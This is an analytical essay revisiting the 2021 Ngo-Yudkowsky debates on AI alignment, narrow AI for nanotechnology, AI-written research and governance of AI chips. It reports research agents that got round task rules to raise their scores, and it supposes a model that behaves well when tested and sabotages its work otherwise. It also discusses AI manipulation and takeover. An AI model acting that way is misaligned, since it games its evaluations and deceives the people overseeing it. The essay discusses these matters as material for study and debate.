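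He also thought that rules are a clumsy substitute for goals. Someone who distrusts an official may write regulations instead of setting a goal, but the world is so complicated that effective regulations would need an unmanageable number of clauses. Ngo agreed and withdrew his general claim that rules come naturally to minds. Tallinn read the log the next day and offered a new defence of rules. He argued that people prefer others to follow rules because rule-followers are easier to predict and trust, and that they accept some loss of competence in return. Developers might reasonably make the same choice if a less competent AI could still do what they need.

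Yudkowsky said he had structural reasons to think that training an AI to obey is harder than training it to make paperclips, and that the next session might start there. Ngo preferred to start with consequentialism. The laser analogy is the closest thing to an explanation in the later discussion, since an obedient AI has to let people interfere with the plan it is carrying out.

### Did Yudkowsky trust one idea too much?

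Towards the end of the 8 September session, Ngo said that Yudkowsky was repeating a mistake from his 2008 debate with Hanson about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at improving it further. AI had since advanced a long way without this. Ngo thought that in both cases Yudkowsky relied too much on one very general idea. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo might have this impression because he didn't understand the idea, and that Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of trusting his abstractions while Hanson trusted worse ones. But Yudkowsky had already admitted that he might have missed something by considering only the errors that Hanson wanted to argue about.

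Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed the discussion on 14 September. According to their log of the session, Ngo argued that powerful abstractions become messier in the real world, which tends to make them less applicable. Yudkowsky replied that his argument about self-improvement had been correct, but that he had claimed only that a sufficiently advanced AI could improve itself rapidly, not that this was how AI would first reach human level. He said he had failed to foresee that developers could get powerful abilities simply by using thousands of chips. He compared this to a company whose ideas about serving a million users may be perfectly sound, but which fails because it cannot hire enough programmers to build the product.

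Ngo answered that Yudkowsky had also been assuming, without saying so, that nothing else would make the idea less relevant. He said this assumption turns a correct argument about the wrong subject into an incorrect one. Yudkowsky said "Sure", and added that people should state such assumptions aloud. Ngo then argued that people who expect a surprising revolution in AI should be less confident in any argument that needs the assumption. Yudkowsky replied that his talk of miracles already allowed for surprises, and that he saw no reason to expect one in that place. He put the overall chance that a miracle would save humanity below 10%, mostly because people seemed unprepared to use one.

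Ngo has the stronger argument about how confident to be. A surprise could make matters worse as well as better, but Yudkowsky's forecast of catastrophe depends on several things happening in the expected order, and he got the order wrong in 2008.

Ngo also asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky's consequentialism rests on this theory, in which an agent weighs each possible outcome by its likelihood and by how much the agent wants it. Ngo said a deep theory should make surprising predictions that turn out to be true, as the theory of evolution has. Yudkowsky answered that expected utility theory predicts ordinary things, for example that a person who wants money will look for a way round a regulation that stops them from making it. People find such predictions too obvious to count. He said there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn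 from, natural selection and humans, and that he would love to have detailed advance predictions but had to reason without them.

A commenter on the published session offered a prediction of the kind Ngo wanted. A bacterium can turn one chemical into another and often back again, using energy each time. If the theory applies to bacteria, biologists should be able to assign each chemical a value so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. The commenter knew of no experiments on this and said that an exception with no hidden purpose would count heavily against the theory. Another participant still wanted to know what would make the theory's proponents give it up, since they could always respond to an apparent exception by looking for a purpose they had missed. Even if the prediction held, it would only show that evolution produces cells that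 don't waste resources. Ngo accepted that very advanced AI would be highly consequentialist, but doubted that the first systems above human level would be.

AI agents now provide a third example, which partly fits Yudkowsky's remark about regulations. A few of the agents that looked for alignment methods in August 2026 got round the rules of their task as a way to get a higher score, though nobody had asked them to. The great majority were not caught cheating, so they probably either did not search for such routes or found them and left them alone. That fits Ngo's picture of systems that pursue goals unevenly. The agents were also working on tasks that lasted hours, with a monitor reading their reasoning, and their rule-breaking was often clumsy. Yudkowsky's prediction concerns much stronger systems, whose good behaviour on a small task may have any of the three explanations that Soares listed.

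## Could a limited AI design nanotechnology safely?

In September and October 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky repeatedly discussed using AI to design nanosystems. An AI that could do this might be able to "melt all GPUs" or do something less drastic. Yudkowsky ranked this task as less dangerous than work on AI code or human psychology, so he hoped that if humanity survived at all, it would be by running a superintelligence only on this kind of engineering.

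Yudkowsky also thought that a large enough act required noticeably better than human skill at nano-engineering. Otherwise, he said, he would be gathering the smartest people left alive to do it directly. This made nano-engineering a good test of Ngo's hope for limited systems. If an AI can surpass humans at something useful while knowing nothing about people, nano-engineering is a likely place for it, because molecules have little to do with politics or persuasion.

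### Beavers and iron claws

On 8 September Yudkowsky asked whether an AI could build nanotechnology the way a beaver builds dams. Such an AI would have specialised abilities but no general ability to learn about new subjects, which might make it safe in some respects. He pointed out that iron claws would help many animals, but none has evolved to look for ore, burn wood into charcoal and smelt the iron in a clay furnace. Humans do such things because they can learn about subjects that evolution never prepared them for.

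He did not think the comparison was reliable. Programs can play chess, though no animal does, because chips perform fast, exact calculations that slow, noisy neurons cannot. He answered his own question with "Perhaps, but not by default". He saw several subproblems he did not know how to solve, and he expected developers to find an easier way to make an AI that could build nanotechnology and kill them.

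In the log that he and Yudkowsky published, Ngo suggested measuring the risk by how much extra reward an AI nano-engineer would get during training from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at nano-engineering. Yudkowsky replied that evolution selected humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, not for building nuclear power stations, yet the same genes enabled them to do all three. Ngo thought this happened only because each human generation has to learn afresh, and they moved on.

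Ngo's measure is useful because it distinguishes between systems. Modelling people doesn't help a model that learns only from the shapes of molecules, but it helps a language model a great deal, because people wrote the text that it learns to predict.

### What AlphaFold could not do

Shortly before he suggested this measure, Ngo had asked how solving protein folding differs from designing nanotechnology that, for example, assembles itself into a computer. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of the chain. Yudkowsky thought Ngo's question might be a crux. He said that if designing protein factories that build nanofactories that build nanomachines required no new kind of thinking, people could "just safely go do that using AlphaFold 3", which would be as safe as AlphaFold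 2. He did not believe this. He said anyone with a specific idea of why nobody had built an AI nano-engineer yet would see that it needs other kinds of thinking.

DeepMind released a real AlphaFold 3 in 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which is a wider version of the same task, not the engineering Yudkowsky had in mind. But the history of protein folding also supports Ngo. Yudkowsky recalled that in 2008 some people doubted that even a superintelligence could solve the problem. A narrow system was enough to solve it, and he admitted he could not have predicted this.

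Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer on 4 October, after Ngo asked what people would know if they had invented this technology themselves. Ngo compared it to knowing how to build a car, which has thousands of parts that each do something specific. He thought the deep principles governing engines were not crucial for building early versions. Yudkowsky said this was historically false, because steam engines did not work until people had the mathematics of heat and its flow. A mechanic can repair an engine without a physics degree only because somebody else worked out the principles first.

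Ngo accepted this, but he conceded too much. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Measurements of heat did help James Watt improve the steam engine in the 1760s, but people had already built working engines by trial and error. Trial and error is harder when the machine is too small to see and may copy itself, which is a better reason than the steam engine for expecting nanotechnology to need theory first.

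Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to need equations or other abstract concepts of a familiar kind that nobody had thought of yet. He imagined a corrected version of *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler's 1992 book on molecular machinery. Ngo concluded that AlphaFold does only a very small part of the work of designing nanotechnology because it cannot produce such concepts. Yudkowsky agreed emphatically, joking that "that is why DeepMind did not take over the world last year". He said AlphaFold lacks both the concepts and the machinery to invent or use them.

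### Running out of examples

Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find increasingly clever ways to use narrow systems. For instance, if there were too few simulations to train on, developers could train another narrow system to help produce them.

Yudkowsky replied that this cannot solve the problem. Real tests of nanomachines are expensive, and accurate simulations would take an infeasible amount of computation. An AI would have to learn from enough real examples before it could invent realistic ones, and developers who had enough real examples could use them to train the nano-engineer directly.

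The argument is sound when experiments are the only source of information. It does not apply to games and formal proofs, because a computer can check any example that an AI makes up. DeepMind even trained AlphaFold 2 partly on its own most confident predictions, for proteins whose structures nobody had measured. Developers can therefore get more out of scarce data than Yudkowsky's reply suggests, but AlphaFold's predictions built on a large collection of measured structures, and nobody has such a collection for machines unlike anything in nature.

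Ngo had argued earlier in the session that AI's impact should grow smoothly because humans will do whatever AI cannot yet do. Yudkowsky agreed that humans would fill these gaps, but expected the resulting industries to be "mostly human plus one thing that pre-AGI does". He also doubted that people would try hard to fill them. He thought companies would make easy money with narrow AI in lightly regulated businesses instead of taking on medicine or housing.

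### The steps towards an invention

Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky would be comfortable publicly discussing the mental steps needed to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky offered a list that he hoped was too vague to help AI developers. He said an inventor has to look beyond familiar approaches, discard generalisations that governed earlier answers and even earlier questions, and find new ways to represent a question. The inventor also has to work out which questions to ask and plan how to answer them. An AI would have to do all this in unfamiliar subjects where developers could not train it directly, because simulating a billion examples would take too much computation.

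He then asked why an AI this powerful would not also notice itself and the humans in the world. Suppose an AI receives a strange measurement from a laboratory. If it is good at working out which questions to ask, it will ask what caused the result. The cause may be the molecule, the instrument, the person who ran it or an earlier mistake by the AI, and an AI that never considered the last three would be a poor scientist.

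An AI can notice people without wanting to harm them, so the question does not prove that a nano-engineer would be dangerous, but it does make it harder to rely on the AI's ignorance. One commenter on the first log proposed hiding many details about the physical world and human biology so that the AI could not model the world well enough to take over. But an AI that designs machines for the open air must know something about human bodies to keep the machines from damaging them.

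Ngo thought there might be another way to do science, in which pattern-matching produces flashes of insight without much connection to their real-world consequences. Yudkowsky said this model was false and a more deliberate, goal-directed one was true. He compared the parts of a mind to the hands of a watch, which seem unrelated until you open the case and see that they share a battery and a timing mechanism. He said flashes of insight come to people who were looking where past success and failure had taught them to look.

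Ngo suspected that this might hold for human scientists only because evolution had hardly optimised people for science. In sport, which is closer to what humans evolved to do, a coach tells a player what to practise, but the player does nearly all the work. Ngo did not develop the comparison and thought the discussion had become very abstract. The comparison suggests that people could choose the problems while an AI supplies trained intuition.

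### How each man's view changed

Ngo said that thinking about nanotechnology made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence will bring a sudden jump in what AI can do. But it also made him expect AGI to take longer, which would leave more time to do interesting things with narrow AI. He therefore counted the argument more against Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, who was more optimistic about scaling up existing systems, than against Christiano's expectation of gradual progress. Near the end of this discussion, he said that walking through the steps made Yudkowsky's position feel more compelling, though he was not sure how much of this came from a general feeling that intelligence is magic.

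Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3 was evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had expected and that GPT-3's task needed shallower thinking than he had supposed. He gave Amodei credit for something like an advance prediction. When Ngo asked what Yudkowsky himself had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about AI before AGI, he could not think of much. GPT-3 did not convince him that enlarging the same design to 300 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and training it on 10 trillion samples would be enough to reach human-level performance.

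His largest concession to Ngo came in September, when he said a nano-engineer might turn out to be possible using "zillions of shallow patterns", without ever learning enough to see the big picture that contains humans. He considered this one of the more plausible miracles anybody could specify in advance. But he refused to plan on it, because he thought people should stay open to any miracle and not start believing in a particular one. He added that bad surprises are slightly more common than good ones for somebody navigating with a bad map.

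These changes brought Ngo and Yudkowsky closer on what the task requires, but they still disagreed about how much people could do before an AI met those requirements. Yudkowsky still worried that his view might be wrong because developers could now buy more shallow thinking than the world had ever seen. Even so, in their 4 October session he forecast that GPT-4 would not write correct science papers, and he doubted that GPT-5 or any other use of shallow methods within five years would.

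### Did the machines write science papers?

He was right about GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and did not start producing reliable science papers. His answer for GPT-5, "largely nope", is harder to judge because he pictured a larger GPT-3 with more training, and OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to reason at length before answering.

By a lenient standard, an AI system wrote an acceptable paper before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which carries a project from idea to manuscript. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers, unaltered, to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept", which placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The developers then withdrew it, as arranged in advance, and the organisers said they would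 in all likelihood have accepted it.

Yudkowsky had already explained why well-reviewed papers written by an AI would not impress him. He thought "publication factories" produce papers full of rearranged scientific sentences that add little to knowledge, and he recalled that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had once got computer-generated nonsense past scientific journals. Ngo observed that, on Yudkowsky's view, narrow AIs could therefore write well-reviewed papers, which made it harder to find a test on which the two men disagreed.

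Evidence from before and after the conversation supports Yudkowsky's distrust of review as a measure. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI developers can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three AI agents write 117 papers across 13 areas of computer science with little guidance, and found that the papers can look competitive when reviewers see only the manuscript.

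### Six days with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions and gave it to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The submissions were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answer. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate allowance for GPUs. The people who had spent months on the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

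They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. However, the agents had done all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the original researchers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

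The agents failed at much the same steps that Yudkowsky had listed in 2021. In the project on detecting when data differ from what a model was trained on, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours after small tests. It had 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead, it argued that no such detector could work, which a reviewer called a "huge leap". In the other project, on the personalities that language models adopt, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. AI reviewers kept telling both agents that their papers were not good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the question.

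Yudkowsky had told Ngo that science has some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, and that it does not work without all of them. The results fit this description well, but they come from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own methods. The study's researchers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, have come out since.

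An agent that chooses its own question does no better on this point. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated them as favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, with low marks for novelty and generality. The paper concludes that such agents now most need to improve at formulating questions that matter. Benchmarks often hide this weakness because people have already formulated the question. *Into the Unknown* (2026), for example, is a benchmark of open scientific problems in which the scientist who wrote the original paper supplies the direction and the criteria for judging the result.

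All of this concerns research that agents can do on a computer, where an experiment takes hours and costs little. Nanotechnology would be harder because its experiments need a laboratory. AI has gone much further in mathematics, as the proofs of 2026 showed, but there a program can check each attempt.

The five-year forecast was partly right. People can now use AI to produce papers that look competent, and some of the mathematics papers contain important new results. Outside mathematics, the best direct evidence up to mid-2026 shows that agents do most of the labour of research but lack the judgement that makes it worth publishing. Yudkowsky had said that an AI able to do science might have accumulated enough shallow learning to amount to something deep, and these agents seem partway to that point.

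### The village idiot and the tenth percentile

In October, Ngo predicted that AIs would do scientific research better than a "village idiot" before anybody reached AGI. Since village idiots and Einsteins have nearly the same kind of brain, he thought it would be surprising if narrow AI's research ability stopped in the small gap between them. Yudkowsky suspected that systems without much general intelligence would reach their limits below the village idiot's level. He also thought it would be odd to have a long period when AIs converse like people and are ambitious enough to run companies but are still not much good at science.

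Ngo replaced the village idiot with a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence, and Yudkowsky said GPT-3 was far below that level. As an experiment, Ngo proposed giving someone an economics textbook for a month and then asking, for instance, whether inflation rises when a government prints money. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks and said the fair comparison was to have the person read 1,000 Reddit arguments about inflation and practise writing more. When Ngo asked what share of people could beat GPT-3 after a month with the textbook, Yudkowsky answered with a shrug.

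Ngo was right that AI would pass less able humans at research. Very few people at the tenth percentile could survey a technical literature and run hundreds of experiments in six days, even with training. But the systems that do this are general language models, not the narrow ones he described, so Yudkowsky could reply that they passed this point by becoming more general. Ngo's argument about the gap looks weaker. At AI research, the agents of mid-2026 were much better than most people but worse than the researchers whose questions they were given, which puts them inside the gap, though they may not stay there for long.

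The agents are also relevant to Yudkowsky's question about noticing humans. These systems know a great deal about people long before they can invent a new technology, because they learned from what people wrote. They seem to know less about themselves. Both Claude agents could check their remaining time and money at any moment, but finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents do not recognise how much they can do in a few hours, because they learned from humans, who work much more slowly.

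### Protein design, five years on

The closest thing to Ngo's limited nano-engineer is the software that biologists use to design proteins. Proteins are molecular machines that already work, so designing new ones is a plausible first step towards the factories that Yudkowsky described. In a typical project, a person decides what the protein should do, one model proposes a shape, another chooses a chain of amino acids that should fold into it, and a laboratory makes and tests the protein. The models learn from protein sequences and structures, which does not require them to model people, and they cannot start a project by themselves.

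Protein design methods have improved quickly. *Emyx* (2026), which presents a faster way to generate proteins atom by atom, cites a series of designed enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions). In 2023, researchers published designs for enzymes that produce light. In 2025 and 2026, they followed these with two families of enzymes that use water to split other molecules. Researchers are also designing moving parts. *SwitchCraft* (2026) describes a way to design proteins that switch between states, and cites earlier work on hinges that change between two shapes in response to a stimulus.

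Current protein design methods have the limits we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument about samples. Wanasekara, Wagle and colleagues (2026), in *Generative machine learning for protein design*, reviewed 59 methods and found that it is still hard to get a protein to do what its designers intended. The methods have trouble outside protein families with many known examples, and researchers still struggle to feed experimental results back into the design process. A machine that copies itself in the open air and recognises a computer chip would be far outside any such family.

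Still, this work goes some way towards what Ngo hoped for. Narrow systems do part of the job, people supply the concepts and the goals, and none of it requires an AI that could take over the world. It has also drawn people into medicine, where Yudkowsky had expected narrow AI to make little difference. Speed is the difficulty, because each round of design has to be followed by laboratory work, and Yudkowsky allowed between three months and two years for the whole pivotal act.

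Developers who want to go faster could have a general agent choose the problems and run the protein models as tools. The protein models would still have no information about people, but the agent would, so the safety of the system would depend on the agent's goals.

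## Could monitoring, persuasion or treaties replace a pivotal act?

An AI that proves theorems or designs proteins does nothing to stop a careless laboratory in another country. Near the end of the 8 September 2021 session, Ngo named two pivotal acts that might stop one, because both work through governments. An AI could help monitor every potential AGI project so closely that the United States and China could build AGI together without either worrying that the other was racing in secret. An AI could also provide arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger compelling enough to scare the most important leaders into slowing the technology down.

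Ngo predicted that Yudkowsky would find both acts too weak, and thought geopolitics was not the best use of their time. Yudkowsky replied briefly. They discussed politics at length only later, in comments on a document Ngo wrote on 25 September and in a chat on 4 October, where Carl Shulman supplied much of the history.

### An AI as inspector

In his published discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky replied that monitoring every AGI project was not politically feasible, given how countries behave "in history books instead of fantasy". He argued that any monitoring countries would accept would be too weak to prevent disaster once the know-how had spread. He added that the AI contributed little to this plan, and asked why people couldn't already do it without AI if it was possible. He also asked people not to try, because it "backfires badly". He did not explain how, but governments that learn what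 AGI could do for them might well start racing to build it.

One possible answer to his question about why people aren't already doing it is that a government that lets foreign inspectors read its code and training records gives away its secrets, because inspectors remember what they read. Ngo did not say what the AI would contribute, but an AI inspector could read everything and report only whether a project had broken the agreed rules, and its operators could then erase it. Both governments would have to trust it to report honestly, which is an alignment problem, but a much smaller one than aligning an AI that designs machines to melt GPUs.

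This does not solve the political problem, because inspectors cannot work in a country that will not admit them. Yudkowsky's doubts were mostly about getting countries to agree.

### Do honest demonstrations count as manipulation?

Yudkowsky replied that "sufficiently compelling arguments" would amount to superhuman manipulation, which he called about the worst domain in which to try to align an AI. An AI that can reliably convince a president of a true warning can probably also convince them of a false one.

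But Ngo had listed demonstrations and proofs as well as arguments, and Yudkowsky's reply addressed only arguments. His objection to an AI that convinces leaders by predicting which words would move them does not apply in the same way to an experiment that other people can repeat. Suppose researchers find that a model behaves well when it can tell that people are testing it and sabotages its work when it cannot. A rival laboratory can run the same test, and a sceptical government can choose its own testers. The model being tested does not need to understand politicians.

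A genuine demonstration can still mislead, because someone has to choose which results to show. An AI that helped choose could pick the most frightening results instead of the most representative ones. People can do this too, and the usual protection is to publish the failed attempts along with the successes.

The harder problem is that honest evidence may not be compelling enough. If leaders see it and carry on, advocates will be tempted to make the case more persuasive, which leads back to what Yudkowsky feared. Whether honest evidence would be enough depends mostly on how governments respond, so his views on alignment do not settle the question.

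Ngo returned to this on 25 September, saying he expected the case for taking alignment seriously to become much stronger as people found more compelling examples of misaligned AI. He thought that finding and publicising such examples was a particularly effective form of advocacy, and that people should prepare for it. In his view, problems become easier to understand and solve as they get closer and more concrete, which is a key reason so many past predictions of doom failed. He had no strong opinion about how compelling the worst examples before a catastrophe would be.

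That matters a lot because the examples people find first will tend to be the ones they can catch and fix. For instance, a monitor caught the cheating agents in the August 2026 study, and a minister who read about the study could reasonably conclude that such monitoring works.

### Ngo's scale of political effort

The document of 25 September, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, compared measures against AI risk by the "amount of competent power" they would need, a combination of how seriously leaders would have to take the danger and how powerful and competent they would have to be. Ngo built a scale from things governments have done, focusing on American effort. The bans on chemical and biological weapons ranked lowest, followed by the response to COVID and nuclear non-proliferation. Above these were the International Space Station, which cost the United States about $75 billion, and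 climate change, on which it had spent more than $154 billion, "but not very effectively". Next came the Apollo programme, which cost $156 billion in 2019 dollars and employed 400,000 people at its peak, and the two world wars ranked highest.

He then placed three measures on the scale:

- The United States and China prevent any other country from becoming a leader in AI. Ngo thought this would take about as much effort as banning chemical and biological weapons.
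- The United States and China enforce a ban on AIs above a certain level of autonomy. He compared this to the fight against climate change, and imagined that the usual forces that make a technology illegal had already turned against autonomous AGI.
- The United States and China launch a joint AGI project in good faith. He compared this to Apollo.

Ngo called these "wild speculations", since he had only just come up with the framework.

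Yudkowsky called the estimate for holding back other countries "wholly false". He thought it would take an effort closer to that of the First World War, including credible threats of military action against countries that had been allies. Governments would have to shut down GPU factories, ban existing clusters and prevent anyone from replacing them, in many countries that were profiting from this hardware. Those countries would be especially unwilling to sign a treaty that let the United States and China forge ahead.

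He argued that chemical weapons had been easier to ban because people found them awful, both the public and the elites saw a common interest in nobody having them, and nobody was making a fortune from equipment that private companies could also use to produce them. He compared banning AI to banning advanced metal-forging techniques already in use, so that nobody could get ahead of the United States and China in making aeroplanes.

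Yudkowsky also found it strange that Ngo ranked the joint project as the hardest measure, since it was the only one the two governments could decide on by themselves. He thought coordination gets harder when more countries must agree, when the agreement must be more complete, and when the countries' elites and people want it less. His argument is stronger than Ngo's, although even two governments would find it difficult to share a technology that might decide who dominates the world. Ngo had been surprised to read that Kennedy and later Johnson offered the Soviet Union a joint Moon mission, and that Khrushchev reportedly came close to accepting. Ngo was not sure how reliable the source was. A joint project would also not stop a third country from building AGI, so it would probably need the coercive measures as well.

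A reader of the published document suggested making a ban on AGI more acceptable by first exploring narrow AI fully, to see how much value would be left for AGI. If narrow systems turned out to be good enough at almost everything people would trust an AI to do, countries would give up little by banning AGI. This would reduce the reluctance that Yudkowsky described only if AGI offered little extra, and he expected AGI to become more profitable the further people pushed it.

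Ngo thought it likely that governments and society would put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had put into fighting COVID, and plausible but not likely that they would match the effort on climate change. By his estimates, they would probably manage to hold back other countries, but probably not enforce a limit on autonomy, and they would fall well short of a joint project. He concluded that the measures required too much effort to justify his initial optimism about governance. Yudkowsky commented that an effort on the scale of the Second World War would begin to buy significant time, but that the world would end before governments came near it.

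### What happened with bombs and germs

On 4 October Soares suggested discussing concrete ways in which things could go right. Ngo was cautious because he did not think he could predict how governments would respond. He was confident only that better options would appear once people understood AI development better. Before modern machine learning, for instance, people thought progress depended mostly on algorithms, so few considered international limits on computing power. Successful nuclear arms control would also have been hard to describe before anyone knew how to enrich uranium.

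Yudkowsky answered that countries had learned specific things about biological weapons and signed specific treaties, and that those treaties had failed. Shulman confirmed this. The Soviet Union built the largest bioweapons programme in history after agreeing to the ban, and the United States could not be certain it was doing so.

Shulman attributed the failure to the powers' lack of interest in biological weapons, which led them to sign treaties with no provisions for verification. He said they did care about nuclear and chemical weapons, and the verification in those treaties worked. The biological treaty also allowed "defensive" research that he considered about as bad as the offensive kind. He thought Gorbachev and Reagan might have agreed on verified dismantling of biological weapons late in the Cold War if nuclear weapons and the collapse of the Soviet Union had not taken priority.

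This explanation fits the Western powers better than the Soviet Union, which cared enough about biological weapons to build a huge programme in secret. A ban on them is also hard to verify, because the equipment for making them resembles that for making vaccines, whereas missile silos are visible from satellites. AI resembles both. The largest training runs need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide, but a copy of a trained model fits on a few disks.

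Shulman described an AI version of the biological weapons treaty, in which governments would sign a nice statement of AI safety principles with nothing to enforce it. They would then all build AGI dangerously without saying so. Yudkowsky called this scenario "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE".

Ngo used nuclear weapons to argue against this pessimism. He said that if somebody in the 1930s had told Yudkowsky how the next 80 years of nuclear weapons would go, Yudkowsky would have called it "insanely optimistic". Ngo imagined him predicting that thirty years after the first bombs, people would be able to build one in their back yards, and governments would not be competent enough to stop them. Ngo admitted that he could not have thought of a good counterargument at the time.

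Yudkowsky answered "Mmmmmmaybe". He agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well compared with earlier history, since the great powers had stopped fighting the largest wars they could sustain. But he said he was not habitually pessimistic. He was more optimistic than most people about global warming, and AGI was almost the only thing he considered this unmanageable.

Ngo also asked about the "anthropic shadow". This is the idea that people can only look back on a history they survived, so the absence of a nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Shulman dismissed such arguments as "always dumb", Yudkowsky said he was happy to do without them, and Ngo agreed to leave the idea aside.

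### Gold and an unlabelled dial

Ngo's example is a good reason to be less confident that governments will fail. However, most of Yudkowsky's explanation for why the bomb was controllable does not apply to AGI. In his account, not every country can mine uranium, and less developed countries had trouble building centrifuges because these stayed at the frontier of technology. He also thought the world had come to revolve around a few great powers that had no interest in letting nuclear technology spread further.

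He then said that a bomb more like AGI would produce "streams of gold", which would grow as the owner turned the bomb up, until at some unpredictable point it ignited the atmosphere. Ngo remarked that nuclear power is a stream of gold in many ways. Yudkowsky later replied that nuclear power stations are more like narrow AI. They create wealth, and some designs help weapons spread, but they have no dial that produces more and more wealth until it reaches an unknown, fatal setting.

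A treaty needs a limit, but nobody knows which level of AI ability would be fatal. If everybody knew, governments could agree to stay below that level, and each would know that exceeding it meant its own destruction. As things stand, any developer can argue that the next step is still safe, and will earn a lot if that is right.

Yudkowsky said he would be much more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if more powerful AGI produced no more wealth than weaker AGI, if AGI consisted entirely of hardware so that better software could not keep making it cheaper, and if the setting that destroyed the world were clearly labeled. He said these changes would make AGI about as manageable as nuclear weapons.

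Ngo expected AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is so much more useful. But he thought that AGI is far more complicated than a very big bomb, so people would discover many details that let them influence its development. Yudkowsky replied that complicated things are not generally easier for governments to control. He accepted one detail that might help, the narrow global supply chain for AI chips.

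### The chip supply chain

That argument came from Shulman. He agreed that banning AI would be much harder than banning chemical weapons, but disagreed that it was like banning metal forging, which is cheap and done all over the world. He said only one supply chain makes the most advanced chips, so control becomes vastly easier if dangerous AI needs large amounts of computing. He also suggested reducing the conflict with allies by sharing the benefits with them, or at least letting them place their own people in American projects to check that the United States kept its promises.

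Yudkowsky changed his mind somewhat in response. The chip supply chain runs through ASML, a Dutch company that makes the lithography machines used to print the finest circuits on silicon. He granted that this might make it possible to control AI chips with the level of cooperation seen in the First World War instead of the Second. He still worried that other countries would copy the supply chain, perhaps by settling for slightly older chips, and that somebody would then have to launch cruise missiles at each new factory.

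He asked what would happen if aliens seized ASML or its staff, to find out how long the control might last. Shulman said that one of ASML's most advanced machines has more than 100,000 parts, many of them unique, and that much of the knowledge is in people's heads. China had spent tens of billions of dollars trying to build its own supply chain and had captured only part of the market for older chips. A trillion dollars would improve its chances, but Shulman thought such a project might waste most of the money. He guessed that the whole world could not rebuild the capacity in two years but could in ten. Yudkowsky thought this sounded reasonable.

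Control of chips also becomes less useful as software improves. Ngo pointed to an OpenAI study, which found that better algorithms had reduced the computing needed for the same result by a factor of 44 over seven years. Suppose that a dangerous AI needs 10,000 chips today and that governments inspect every cluster of more than 1,000. At that rate, a developer would need only about 230 chips after seven years, well below the limit, and about five after fourteen.

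Yudkowsky accepted that the great powers could keep an AGI locked up for seven years while software improved by this much, but only under certain conditions. Governments would have to control all the chips used to train neural networks, with no public GPU farms left. The AGI would also have to be like a nuclear weapon, in that its dangers were clearly marked and nobody was tempted to turn it up.

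He worried more about a switch to an entirely different kind of algorithm, which he thought often brings far larger gains than making an existing one more efficient. His example was deep learning. Around 2006, researchers found a way to train networks with more layers, which drew attention to the problem that had held such networks back. Netflix had offered a million dollars for better predictions of its users' film ratings, and neural networks were not prominent among the solutions. After another change like this, he said, the great powers would have to lock down individual GPUs.

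Ngo did not expect another such change, partly because neural networks seemed to him to have improved fairly continuously over decades. He asked whether algorithms rather than a lack of computing power had held them back for much of that time. Yudkowsky said yes, and advised him to ask two people who had been there at the time, separately, and see whether their answers matched. Ngo said he would look into it.

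A reader of the log similarly concluded that as algorithms steadily improve, governments trying to prevent the spread of AGI would have to move from watching chip factories to watching every GPU. The reader compared this to Nick Bostrom's scenario in which almost anybody can make a weapon of mass destruction.

Shulman's supply chain argument and OpenAI's factor of 44 suggest that chip control could provide several years of delay. Control of the supply chain would last two to ten years if nobody used force against copies of it, and during that time governments would need to watch for ever smaller amounts of hardware. The delay would be valuable if people used it to solve alignment or negotiate something more durable, but it would not end the acute risk period by itself.

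### No plan yet, and two cruxes

At the end of the chat on 4 October, Ngo said that his next important step was probably to develop some concrete governance plans that he was excited about, which he expected to take quite a long time. He added that this was in some sense his full-time job, but that he felt well behind people who had specialised in governance for longer.

On 8 September he had given other reasons for avoiding the subject. He felt less expert in geopolitics than in questions about how minds work, and he thought it more sensitive for him to make public claims about it. Soares offered to remove sensitive passages from the record. Yudkowsky was a little reluctant to have discussions they planned to delete, because the rest would then be harder for readers to follow. The published argument about politics is therefore short and one-sided. Yudkowsky criticised proposals that Ngo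 had barely begun to develop, and neither man described a treaty in enough detail for the other to test it.

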